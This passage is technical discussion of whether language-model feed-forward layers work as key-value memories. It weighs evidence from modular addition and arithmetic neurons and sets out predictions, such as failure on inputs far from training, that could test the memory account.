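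Blending causes cross-talk between unrelated facts, but it is useful when the stored values follow a rule. Even the modular addition layer fits this description, as a set of keys at evenly spaced phases whose values blend into the right answer. The two accounts are compatible, but the reply makes the word "memory" so broad that it excludes little. The Hebbian theorem showed that any layer is formally a memory of almost any inputs, so the memory description is informative only where it leads to predictions that could fail.

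If a feed-forward layer is a key-value memory, replacing a neuron's value should change the output mainly for inputs that match its key, and in the direction of the new content. The effects of switching off the arithmetic neurons suggest that they come fairly close to this. But in the modular addition layer that Yip and colleagues studied, each neuron is active for about half of the possible sums at its frequency, so changing one value would slightly disturb many answers and could not correct just one.

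A memory that blends its entries should become unreliable on inputs far from anything in training, whereas a general algorithm should keep working. For example, a neuron for results between 150 and 180 doesn't help compute a result of 15,000. Nikankin and colleagues used only numbers that fit into a single token, so their experiments don't test this prediction.

The memory description also predicts that a model has to learn and store each arbitrary fact separately. A rule for addition applies to new pairs of numbers without further training, but a model can't infer that Dublin is the capital of Ireland from the capitals of other countries.
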